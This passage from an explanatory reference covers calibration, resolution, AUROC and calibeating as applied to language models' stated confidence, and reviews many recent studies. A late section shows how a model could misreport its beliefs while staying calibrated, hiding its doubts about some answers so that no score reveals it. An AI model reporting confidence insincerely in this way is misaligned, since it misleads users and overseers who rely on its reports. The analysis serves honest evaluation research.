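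For example, suppose the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on the warm island and one below on the cold island. The temperature then exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Someone who always reports those percentages for the two islands gets a pooled resolution of 0.117, almost half the maximum, and an AUROC of 0.84.

This happens because the pooled base rate is 50%, so a forecaster gets credit for beating a 50% forecast that no islander would make. Hamill and Juras connect this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each part.

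The effect can also be large in real data. Hamill and Juras used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones, to score 25 winters of forecasts of whether at least 5 mm of rain would fall at places across the United States. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the locations. It fell to about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls there, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

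Pooling also makes good and mediocre forecasts harder to tell apart. If the islands' climates are different enough, everyone scores close to perfect.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately where there is enough data, though small groups give noisy scores. They advise checking that a forecast of the local climate scores zero before trusting the scoring method. A similar check for a language model would be to use the average accuracy of each answer's topic as its confidence and compute the AUROC. If the model's own reports have no higher an AUROC, they may reflect little more than the topic.

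Some AI researchers already score groups separately. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) compute the AUROC within each of four sets of questions about audio and images, and use the average as their summary instead of the pooled figure. A single figure can hide large differences between groups. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which compares 33 models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, one model had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but scored 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science.

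Topic base rates can be informative. A visitor who doesn't know which island is the warm one can learn that from the forecasts. Whether a pooled score overstates the value of a system's reports therefore depends on what the user already knows.

### When the confidence is constant but the answer is informative

Suppose a model has to choose the better of two options, gets it right 60% of the time, and always reports 60% confidence. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but they have no resolution because they don't separate its right choices from its wrong ones. Following its advice is still better than tossing a coin.

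The useful information is in the model's choice, and the Brier decomposition shows this if we change the event to "option A is better than option B". Picking A then counts as a 60% forecast, and picking B as a 40% forecast. If A is better in half of the cases and the model is equally reliable whichever option it picks, the frequency with which A is better in each group differs from the base rate of 0.5 by 0.1.

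| Event being forecast | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice is right | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Option A is better | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Both events have the same Brier score, but the second has a little resolution. Foster and Hart note that a forecaster's groups don't need numerical labels. The labels could be "a nice day" and "a red day" or, here, "picked A" and "picked B".

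The calculation depends on the options being balanced. Suppose the option listed first is better 60% of the time, and the model always picks it and reports 60% confidence. The model is still perfectly calibrated, but its choice carries no information. Shuffling the options would reveal this, because the model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

The base-rate argument therefore applies to a model's confidence reports, not its answers. A model that picks the right person from thousands of possible names 60% of the time gives very informative answers, even if it reports 60% confidence in every one.

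### Guaranteed calibration without any knowledge

A constant report passes the calibration test only if the base rate stays the same. If it rains on half the days this year and hardly ever next year, a forecaster who keeps saying 50% will fail. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run even without knowing the base rate, whatever the weather.

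Forecasting can be described as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and Nature picks the outcomes. If the method involves no random choices, Nature can always make the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. Every number the forecaster uses is then at least 50 points away from how often it rains after that forecast. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, and Nature can't see each day's random choice in advance, the forecaster can make the gap between forecasts and frequencies as small as they like.

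*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a procedure simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the forecaster can say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each forecast. The tally is the number of rainy days among the days given that forecast, minus the number the forecast implies. If it rained on six of the ten days with a 40% forecast, the tally for 40% is 6 − 4 = +2. If it rained on four of the ten days with a 50% forecast, the tally is 4 − 5 = −1.

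Each day, the forecaster uses any number whose tally is zero. If no number has a zero tally, the forecaster finds two neighbouring numbers, the lower with a positive tally and the upper with a negative one, and picks between them at random. Such a pair must exist, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive. Each number's chance of being picked is inversely proportional to the size of its tally, ignoring its sign. Here the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

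To see why this works, take the sum of the squared tallies as a measure of how bad the record is. Write G for the tally of the chosen forecast c, and a for the weather, 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The day adds a − c to the tally, so the sum of squares changes by

2G(a − c) + (a − c)²

Averaged over the random choice, the first part is

2 × [1/3 × 2 × (a − 0.4) − 2/3 × 1 × (a − 0.5)] = 2 × 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.13

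The weather, a, cancels out, so the expected contribution from this part is the same whether or not it rains. It is small because the two forecasts are only ten points apart. The second part adds at most 1 a day, which is negligible in the long run because persistent miscalibration would make the sum of squares grow with the square of the number of days. Foster and Hart show that a slight variant of the procedure keeps the average long-run gap to half a step, which is five percentage points here and smaller with finer steps.

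The procedure uses only its own track record. It chooses each forecast so that the new error tends to offset past ones, and Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" is a better name for this than "forecasting". Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibeating Made Simple* that a calibration test alone therefore cannot distinguish an expert from someone using an uninformative procedure.

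Foster and Hart think this may partly explain why well-known forecasters are well calibrated. They cite the website FiveThirtyEight, where events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, across 107,962 forecasts. They don't claim that such forecasters consciously balance their errors, and they note that forecasters are also judged by Brier scores, and this trick can't guarantee a good one.

The theorem applies only in the long run, and only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making later forecasts. A language model that answers a fixed set of test questions gets no such feedback. If it is well calibrated without any information about individual answers, it is more likely to be reporting the same well-chosen confidence for every question, or the base rate for each topic.

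The guarantee also fails if the outcome can respond to the number actually announced. Foster and Hart propose a weaker standard for that situation, called continuous calibration, which largely groups together nearby forecasts such as 69.9% and 70%. A forecaster can meet this standard without randomizing, even if everyone sees the forecast before the outcome is settled.

### Calibeating

A forecaster who knows something about the weather would lose by switching to this procedure, because it ignores what they know. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. For the Brier score, this means removing the calibration term without increasing the refinement term. They call this "calibeating" because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the size of the old calibration term.

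Their simplest method, the rule from the previous section, replaces each forecast with the average outcome of earlier cases that got the same forecast.

In the alternating-rain example, the forecaster who says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days has a Brier score of 0.0625. The rule has no history to use on the first two days, so we assume the new forecast is 50% on both. From the third day on, it is 100% on every wet day and 0% on every dry day, which gives a Brier score of 0.005 after 100 days. F2 says 50% every day, so the rule can only produce the running average of past rain, and the Brier score stays at about 0.25.

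The rule does almost as well as labels chosen in hindsight because of an identity for the variance. For the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ in one group,

Σ (xᵢ − final average)² = Σ (1 − 1/i) × (xᵢ − average of the earlier ones)²

The left side is the total squared error with the best label chosen in hindsight. The right side is the total squared error from using earlier averages, minus 1/i of the i-th squared error for each i. So the extra error from the i-th case is at most 1/i, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is at most ln n + 1. For a group of 1,000 cases, the extra error is less than 8 in total, or 0.008 per case.

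Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* shows a flaw in this simple rule. Suppose the original forecaster says the same thing every day and the weather alternates again, this time starting with a dry day. The new forecast is the running average, beginning at 50%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% takes it on day 1, which is dry. The average falls to 0%, so they leave it at home on day 2, and it rains. On day 3 the average is back to 50%, so they take the umbrella, and it is dry again. They are wrong every day, though they would have been right half the time if they had always taken it. The Brier score barely reflects this, because the forecasts soon stay close to 50%. However, the forecasts are not calibrated, since it never rains after a forecast of exactly 50%.

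Foster and Hart's remedy is to run a randomized calibration procedure separately on each of the original forecaster's groups. In the result, which they call complete calibeating, the new forecasts match the frequencies within every combination of old and new forecast, up to a small error. For any decision with bounded stakes, someone who has the new forecast gains nothing from also seeing the old one.

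Two other papers from 2026 generalized the results on calibeating. Chen and colleagues proved that calibeating is as hard as a standard machine learning problem, doing nearly as well over time as the best single number chosen in hindsight. A method can calibeat by solving that problem separately for each of the original forecaster's groups. It follows that for the Brier score, no method can make the total extra loss grow fundamentally more slowly than the logarithm of the number of cases.

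Chen and colleagues also gave the first method for yes-or-no events that is calibrated and still achieves this logarithmic rate. With Foster and Hart's earlier combined method, the extra loss grew roughly with the cube root of the number of cases. The new method can also calibeat many forecasters at once, with an additional loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta independently found the same connection in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (2026). They contribute a single procedure whose forecasts calibeat under many scores at once, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, whereas Chen and colleagues' method with the logarithmic rate has to be set up for one score.

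An operator who regularly learns which of a language model's answers were right could apply these methods to the model's confidence reports. The guarantees are relative to how well the original reports separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports the base rate doesn't separate them at all, so there would be nothing to preserve.

### Why calibration is still worth having

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper defends calibration as a common language between the people who make forecasts and the people who use them. A traveller who lands in a new city and hears a 70% chance of rain can decide about an umbrella right away if the forecast is calibrated. The traveller lacks the experience that may have taught locals what an uncalibrated forecast means.

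Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the team that bought the stock had learned to order more than the forecast amount. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

If a forecaster's errors are stable, a table that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies works as well as calibration. But if events given a 70% chance happen 50% of the time one year and 90% the next, users have to keep revising the table. They don't need to do this if the forecaster stays calibrated from year to year.

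Foster and Hart have since proved, again assuming bounded stakes, that forecasts are calibrated in the long run if and only if everyone who acts on them at face value has no regret. No regret means that the person could not have done better by reading the numbers differently, for instance by treating every 70% as 50%.

However, regret only compares different ways of using the same forecasts. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs $1 a day, getting wet costs $3, and it rains every other day. A traveller who uses F2's constant 50% forecast does best by carrying the umbrella every day, for $1 a day. A traveller who uses F1's forecasts carries it only on wet days and pays an average of 50 cents a day. Neither has any regret, even though the traveller using F2 pays twice as much.

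## Calibration and discrimination measured in language models

Measurements on real language models show milder versions of the constant reporter. Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals on the same questions and found that the signal with the lowest ECE also had the lowest resolution.

### Three signals on the same questions

They tested five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Four were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and one was a base model without that training. The six question sets were popular facts, obscure facts, short factual questions from SimpleQA, grade-school arithmetic problems, easier competition mathematics, and harder competition mathematics. Each combination of a model and a question set, which they call a cell, had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing.

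The model stated its confidence by choosing one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. The other two signals were agreement among ten sampled answers and the output of a probe trained to predict that agreement. The researchers then recalibrated the signals within each cell.

The registered prediction was that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. The prediction failed. On all the test data, ECE was 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and differences that small could easily be chance.

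Those figures cover different questions for each signal. The fairer comparison uses the 842 test questions that had all three, of which the models got 28% right:

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
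| Agreement | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Anyone choosing by ECE would pick stated confidence and get half the resolution of agreement. Agreement's calibration term is 0.006 worse, but its resolution is 0.032 better, so it wins easily on the Brier score. (It also costs about ten times as much to compute.)

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of stated confidence to its closeness to the base rate. In nine of the ten cells that contributed questions, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%. The researchers suspect that agreement has a higher ECE because ten samples give a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1.

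The published numbers nearly satisfy Murphy's identity. The exact base rate is 0.2815, so the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023.

| Signal | Sum of the three terms | Brier score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.1724 | 0.1713 | −0.0011 |
| Probe | 0.1529 | 0.1524 | −0.0005 |
| Agreement | 0.1466 | 0.1465 | −0.0001 |

The remainder comes from sorting the reports into ten bins. A negative remainder means that higher reports within the same bin went with right answers somewhat more often, which the binned resolution does not count. This affects stated confidence the most, but counting the whole remainder as resolution would raise its resolution only to 0.0327.

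### What limits the result

The low ECE of stated confidence is due in large part to the recalibration. When asked for a plain percentage instead of a label, the models gave 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, far above their accuracy of 28%. The study therefore shows that stated confidence can have a low ECE and little resolution after recalibration, but it doesn't show that these models were well calibrated beforehand.

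The matched comparison also covers only 10 of the 30 cells, mainly because stated confidence was usable in 12. A rule set in advance excluded stated confidence from any cell where it took fewer than three distinct values, which removed all six of the base model's cells. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the cases where stated confidence was least informative, so it probably overstates how informative stated confidence is.

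A harder problem is that the resolution figures pool cells of different difficulty, much as Hamill and Juras pooled two islands with different climates. Recalibrating within a cell pulls every signal toward that cell's accuracy, so even a report that never varied within a cell would have some pooled resolution. This appears to have happened. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

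All three signals probably share this part of their resolution, so removing it would make stated confidence look worse relative to agreement. For example, if 0.02 of each figure came from differences between cells, stated confidence would keep 0.012 and agreement 0.044, almost four times as much. Computing resolution within each cell would test this, although the estimates would be noisy with 100 test questions per cell.

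These results all come from small models in a single family, and the models' stated confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. The researchers used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, the five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. They had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice.

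This is partly because a number that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Some responses also contradict each other. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

### Saturation

Stated confidence is saturated when almost every answer gets a number near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the answers got a confidence of 95% or higher, although the models' accuracy ranged from 59% to 76%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

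Cacioli applied a screening test from clinical psychology, and all seven models failed it. The test is stricter than necessary. It fails any system that puts more than 95% of its reports on the same side of 50%, counting exactly 50% as high. It would even fail the invented system from the start of this reference, which reports either 90% or 50%, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74. The share of answers given with at least 95% confidence is stronger evidence, because it shows directly how little the confidence reports varied.

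Asking for one of ten verbal categories instead of a percentage did not help and disrupted the answers themselves, with five of the seven models getting fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli used one short prompt for each format and always took the model's most likely output. He also notes that other researchers found more graded confidence in a larger model. Averaged over the seven small models, confidence was still lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

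In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli reports that Gemma 3 4B was even more saturated, stating at least 95% confidence in 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Uncertainty computed from the first token's probabilities reached 0.701, so those probabilities contained information about which answers were correct that the stated confidence mostly lacked.

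Saturated confidence scores can still partly rank answers by correctness. Gemma got 57% of the questions right. If every answer with confidence below 95% had been wrong and all the others had the same confidence, its AUROC would have been only 0.527. Some of the measured 0.554 must therefore come from differences among confidence scores between 95% and 100%.

Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another,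 but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

### How accuracy changes a calibration score

A saturated model can have an excellent ECE if the questions are easy enough. A model that reports 95% confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.02 on a test where it gets 93% right and 0.55 on a test where it gets 40% right, even though its reports are equally uninformative on both.

Xi and colleagues found that the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was 0.18 on TriviaQA (73% of answers correct), 0.53 on EntityQuestions (27% correct), and 0.66 on SimpleQA (7% correct). But AUROC was almost the same on TriviaQA (0.825) and EntityQuestions (0.812). Resolution fell somewhat between those two sets, from 0.059 to 0.040, but the calibration term worsened much more, rising from 0.052 to 0.297.

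The same effect distorts comparisons between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of them right. Its scores are

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model always reports the same confidence q, and q is above one half, its Brier score improves as its accuracy rises. Its ECE also improves as long as the model is overconfident. For example, two models that always report 95% have ECEs of 0.05 and 0.35 if one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36. The more accurate model would rank as better calibrated on a leaderboard, although both models report the same confidence for every answer.

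To compare models on more equal terms, the researchers control for accuracy in three ways:

- They keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically about 78% of the total.
- They keep all the answers but reweight one model's so that its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice.
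- They collect both models' answers and have each model rate all of them.

They applied these controls to pairs of small and large models, and to the same models with extended reasoning switched on and off, using five question sets and three kinds of confidence signal. Rankings often reversed, and in some settings the model that had looked better calibrated lost its lead in 53% of the size comparisons and 65% of the reasoning comparisons. The original winner kept its lead under all three controls in only 28% of the 120 comparisons by expected calibration error (ECE).

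These reversals show that raw ECE is a poor guide to which model handles confidence better. However, the controlled scores no longer measure calibration in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Reweighting the first model to an accuracy of 60% gives it an ECE of 0.20, even though it reported its own success rate correctly. The controlled scores measure how confident a model is when it is right and when it is wrong, regardless of how often each happens.

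AUROC already has that property. Counting every right answer 0.75 times and every wrong one twice leaves it unchanged, because it only compares right answers with wrong ones. It still depends on which questions are in the test, so two models need to answer the same questions for their AUROCs to be comparable.

### Badly calibrated reports that still rank well

Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 on EntityQuestions but an ECE above 0.5, so stated confidence can discriminate well even when its numbers are badly wrong. However, Xi and colleagues pooled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. The AUROC may therefore mostly reflect which questions the model tends to answer correctly, as they found for their probe.

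Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted all of them over about three weeks. The researchers removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%.

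| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Reporting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and reporting the true base rate of 10% would have scored 0.093. But AUROC was 0.714. The 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. Their success rate was 24%, compared with 7% for the rest, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with those 17.

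Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, computed from the five groups in the table, gives a calibration term of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty term of 0.093. Miscalibration therefore accounts for about three quarters of the score, and resolution is about a tenth of its maximum. Part of that resolution may be chance, since sorting these problems into five groups at random would produce a resolution of about 0.004 on average.

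The AUROC is uncertain for the same reason. With nine successes, its standard error is about 0.1 by the usual formula. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two of the solved problems were closely linked, as were three others. The model had already discarded every problem it rated below 50%, so this test would not have shown any skill it has at recognizing hopeless problems.

Further training can also turn saturated reports into informative ones that are still miscalibrated. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question were right. The preregistered version failed because it kept only questions whose most common answer was right, leaving almost no training examples with low confidence. An exploratory version that kept all questions raised AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774.

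The trained model used only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%, each for about half its answers. It was right on 77% of the answers at 95% and 22% of those at 5%. This gives a resolution of about 0.075 and a calibration term of about 0.031, which recalibration could mostly remove. The training changed more than the confidence reports, since it also reduced the model's accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%.

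A model's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones on one task but not on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. For the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models in the study, the low-confidence answers were more likely to be correct than the rest, so sending those to a human reviewer would have been the wrong choice. Someone who knew this could treat low confidence as evidence that an answer was correct, but only on that task.

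### Confidence before and after solving

The timing of a confidence report also matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve each problem and told them not to attempt it yet. After the models attempted the problem, Kale showed them their own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The study used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

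| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

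Claude's confidence on mathematics problems was useless for separating right from wrong answers before it solved them, but quite good afterwards. On logic puzzles, solving the problem worsened both the calibration (ECE) and the discrimination (AUROC) of its confidence. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic puzzles fell by 0.2 after solving, while its AUROC barely changed, as one would expect if it mostly lowered its confidence on all the puzzles. Someone who saw only the ECE would wrongly conclude that it had become much better at telling which puzzles it had solved correctly.

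Stronger models can also have a low ECE but modest discrimination. In the trivia results, Claude's ECE before answering was 0.071, the lowest in the table, but its AUROC was 0.656.

For AUROC, the 95% intervals before and after solving overlap in every case except Claude on mathematics. For ECE, they don't overlap for either model on logic. Kale limited every response to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions. If so, part of the improvement after solving could come from the model detecting that its answer was unfinished.

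A model's confidence report takes less compute to get before it solves a problem than after, and the earlier report can help an operator decide whether to attempt the problem. Kale concludes that these earlier reports are generally too poorly calibrated for such decisions. For Claude on logic puzzles, however, they ranked problems better than the later reports did.

Kale repeated the experiment in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the questions changed ECE by at most about 0.05. But on 201 new questions about local events, ECE before answering was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, and their AUROCs were 0.521 and 0.558. These questions differed from the English ones in more than their local subject, so the cause is uncertain. Still, Claude's good calibration on English trivia would have been a poor predictor of its results on the local questions.

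### AI forecasters

When a model forecasts future events, the right answers cannot have been in its training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* used 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, half of them resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. The models received only the question and could not search for information.

On the later questions, always reporting the base rate would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. Qwen2.5-32B's score was statistically indistinguishable from the base-rate score, and Qwen2.5-7B's was worse.

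The study also split the Brier score of Claude Opus into Murphy's terms:

| Questions | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Resolved after June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions because the outcomes were more lopsided and its forecasts were better calibrated. But the forecasts were less informative, with resolution falling from 21% of the uncertainty term to 16%. Opus's Brier score was better than that of always reporting the base rate by 0.026 on the earlier questions and 0.022 on the later ones.

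A likely reason is that the model had read about some of the earlier events during training and had to guess at the later ones. More cautious guesses would be better calibrated and less informative. The average correlation between the four Claude models' squared errors also rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Forecasters who stay close to the base rate make nearly the same errors, because those errors depend almost entirely on what happens, but shared knowledge could have the same effect.

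Even the resolution of 0.034 may overstate how much information Opus's forecasts contained about individual events. The questions covered nine subject areas, and forecasts based only on how often each kind of question resolves to "yes" would have some resolution. The study did not compare the models with the market's own prices, so it is also unclear how much more resolution was possible.

The best-calibrated model can differ from the one that discriminates best, even among forecasters trained on the same kind of question. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with five proper scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the highest AUROC, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

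## Whether a calibrated report states what the model believes

A model with good calibration and discrimination may still not be reporting what it believes. Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC depend only on reports and outcomes, so two models with identical reports and outcomes get identical scores even if their beliefs differ.

Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, pointed out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) cites this remark as a sign that researchers want more than accurate percentages. Many hope to train honest models, so they need to know how confident a model really is.

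### How a calibrated report can hide a belief

Suppose a model has a calibrated belief p about each of its answers, so a share p of the answers to which it privately gives probability p are right. It then merges answers with different values of p into larger groups, and for each group it reports r, the average of p. The share of right answers in a merged group is

P(right | group) = average of p in the group = r

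because each set of answers with the same p contributes right answers at the rate p. So the new reports are calibrated too. (This assumes that the model forms its groups without using anything that predicts correctness better than p does.)

Merging does cost resolution. The resolution of calibrated reports is simply their variance, and by the law of total variance,

variance of p = variance of r + average variance of p within the merged groups

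The left side is the resolution the model would have if it reported its beliefs, and the variance of r is the resolution of its actual reports. The difference is the variance of p within the merged groups. The calibration term is zero either way and the uncertainty term doesn't change, so the Brier score gets worse by that difference.

Suppose the model's beliefs match those of the earlier sorting reporter, with 90% confidence in fifty answers (45 right) and 30% in the other fifty (15 right). If it reports 60% for every answer, it stays perfectly calibrated because 60 of the 100 answers are right, but its resolution falls from 0.09 to zero.

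The model could also hide its doubts about only some answers. Of the fifty answers it believes are 30% likely to be right, it could group ten, three of them right, with the fifty it is more confident in, 45 of which are right. It would then report 80% for all sixty, and 48 of them, or 80%, would be right. It would report 30% for the remaining forty, of which 12 would be right. Both reported confidence levels would be calibrated, but for ten answers the report would be 50 points above what the model believes. Resolution would fall only from 0.09 to 0.06, and an evaluator who doesn't know the model's beliefs couldn't tell that 0.09 was possible. A model that was unable to distinguish those ten answers from the better fifty would produce the same reports.

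### Sincerity and calibration

A report is sincere if it matches the model's belief. It can be sincere, calibrated, both or neither. The table shows one example of each combination for the same 100 answers, plus the case where someone corrects the model's numbers before the user sees them. The two percentages in each cell are for the fifty better answers and the fifty worse ones.

| Case | Model believes | User sees | Calibration term | Resolution |
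|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and calibrated | 90%, 30% | 90%, 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Insincere and calibrated | 90%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere and miscalibrated | 100%, 40% | 100%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Insincere and miscalibrated | 90%, 30% | 100%, 40% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Recalibrated from outside | 100%, 40% | 90%, 30% | 0 | 0.09 |

The sincere but overconfident model and the one that exaggerates get the same scores because they give the same reports, and more test data of this kind would not distinguish them. They need different remedies, though, because the overconfident model needs better beliefs, while the exaggerating model already has them and needs a reason to report them. The next section discusses what might lead a model to misreport.

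In the last row, the user gets the best possible numbers for these two groups, but they come from an operator, not the model. The operator learned from past results that answers the model labeled 100% were right 90% of the time and those it labeled 40% were right 30% of the time, and changed the labels to match. Training could have a similar effect inside the model. If the model learned to report ten points less than it believed, its reports would be insincere but calibrated and informative, and most users would be better off.

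Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give a real example of outside recalibration in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions with a temperature of 4.1, which brought the ECE down to 0.046. The correction is large: probabilities of 98% for one option and 2% for its only rival would become about 72% and 28%.

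The 98% may not be what GPT-4o believed. The rescaled numbers predicted whether GPT-4o would decline to answer a question better than the raw ones did, explaining 15% of the variation instead of 6%. If belief is whatever guides a model's choices, the rescaled number may be closer to it than the raw number the model computed.

### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and Keeling and Street describe two ways to understand one. Mentalists take a credence to be a real state of mind that combines with the agent's desires to cause behavior. Behaviorists take it to be a number worked out from the agent's choices. On their view, someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a credence of 70% in rain.

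Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual measurements could be wrong even if credences exist. If a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and names David Fincher 95 times, researchers may conclude that it is about 95% confident. But they have only measured how often the model gives that answer, and they need a further argument to treat that frequency as a degree of belief.

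*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical definition. A model counts as believing something if it says so when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and if its answers to related questions are consistent with that belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked directly, and should give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital.

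Some models may have no settled belief about how likely their answers are to be right. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the Qwen models' stated confidence barely correlated across three ways of asking for it, or with their other confidence signals before recalibration. If a model has a settled belief about an answer, its stated confidence shouldn't depend this much on the form of the question.

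However, a person can have a stable opinion and still be bad at putting a number on it. The percentages in that study also hardly varied. The probe did agree moderately with the consistency of repeated answers in most combinations of model and question set, but this is weak support for a shared underlying state because the researchers had trained the probe to predict that consistency.

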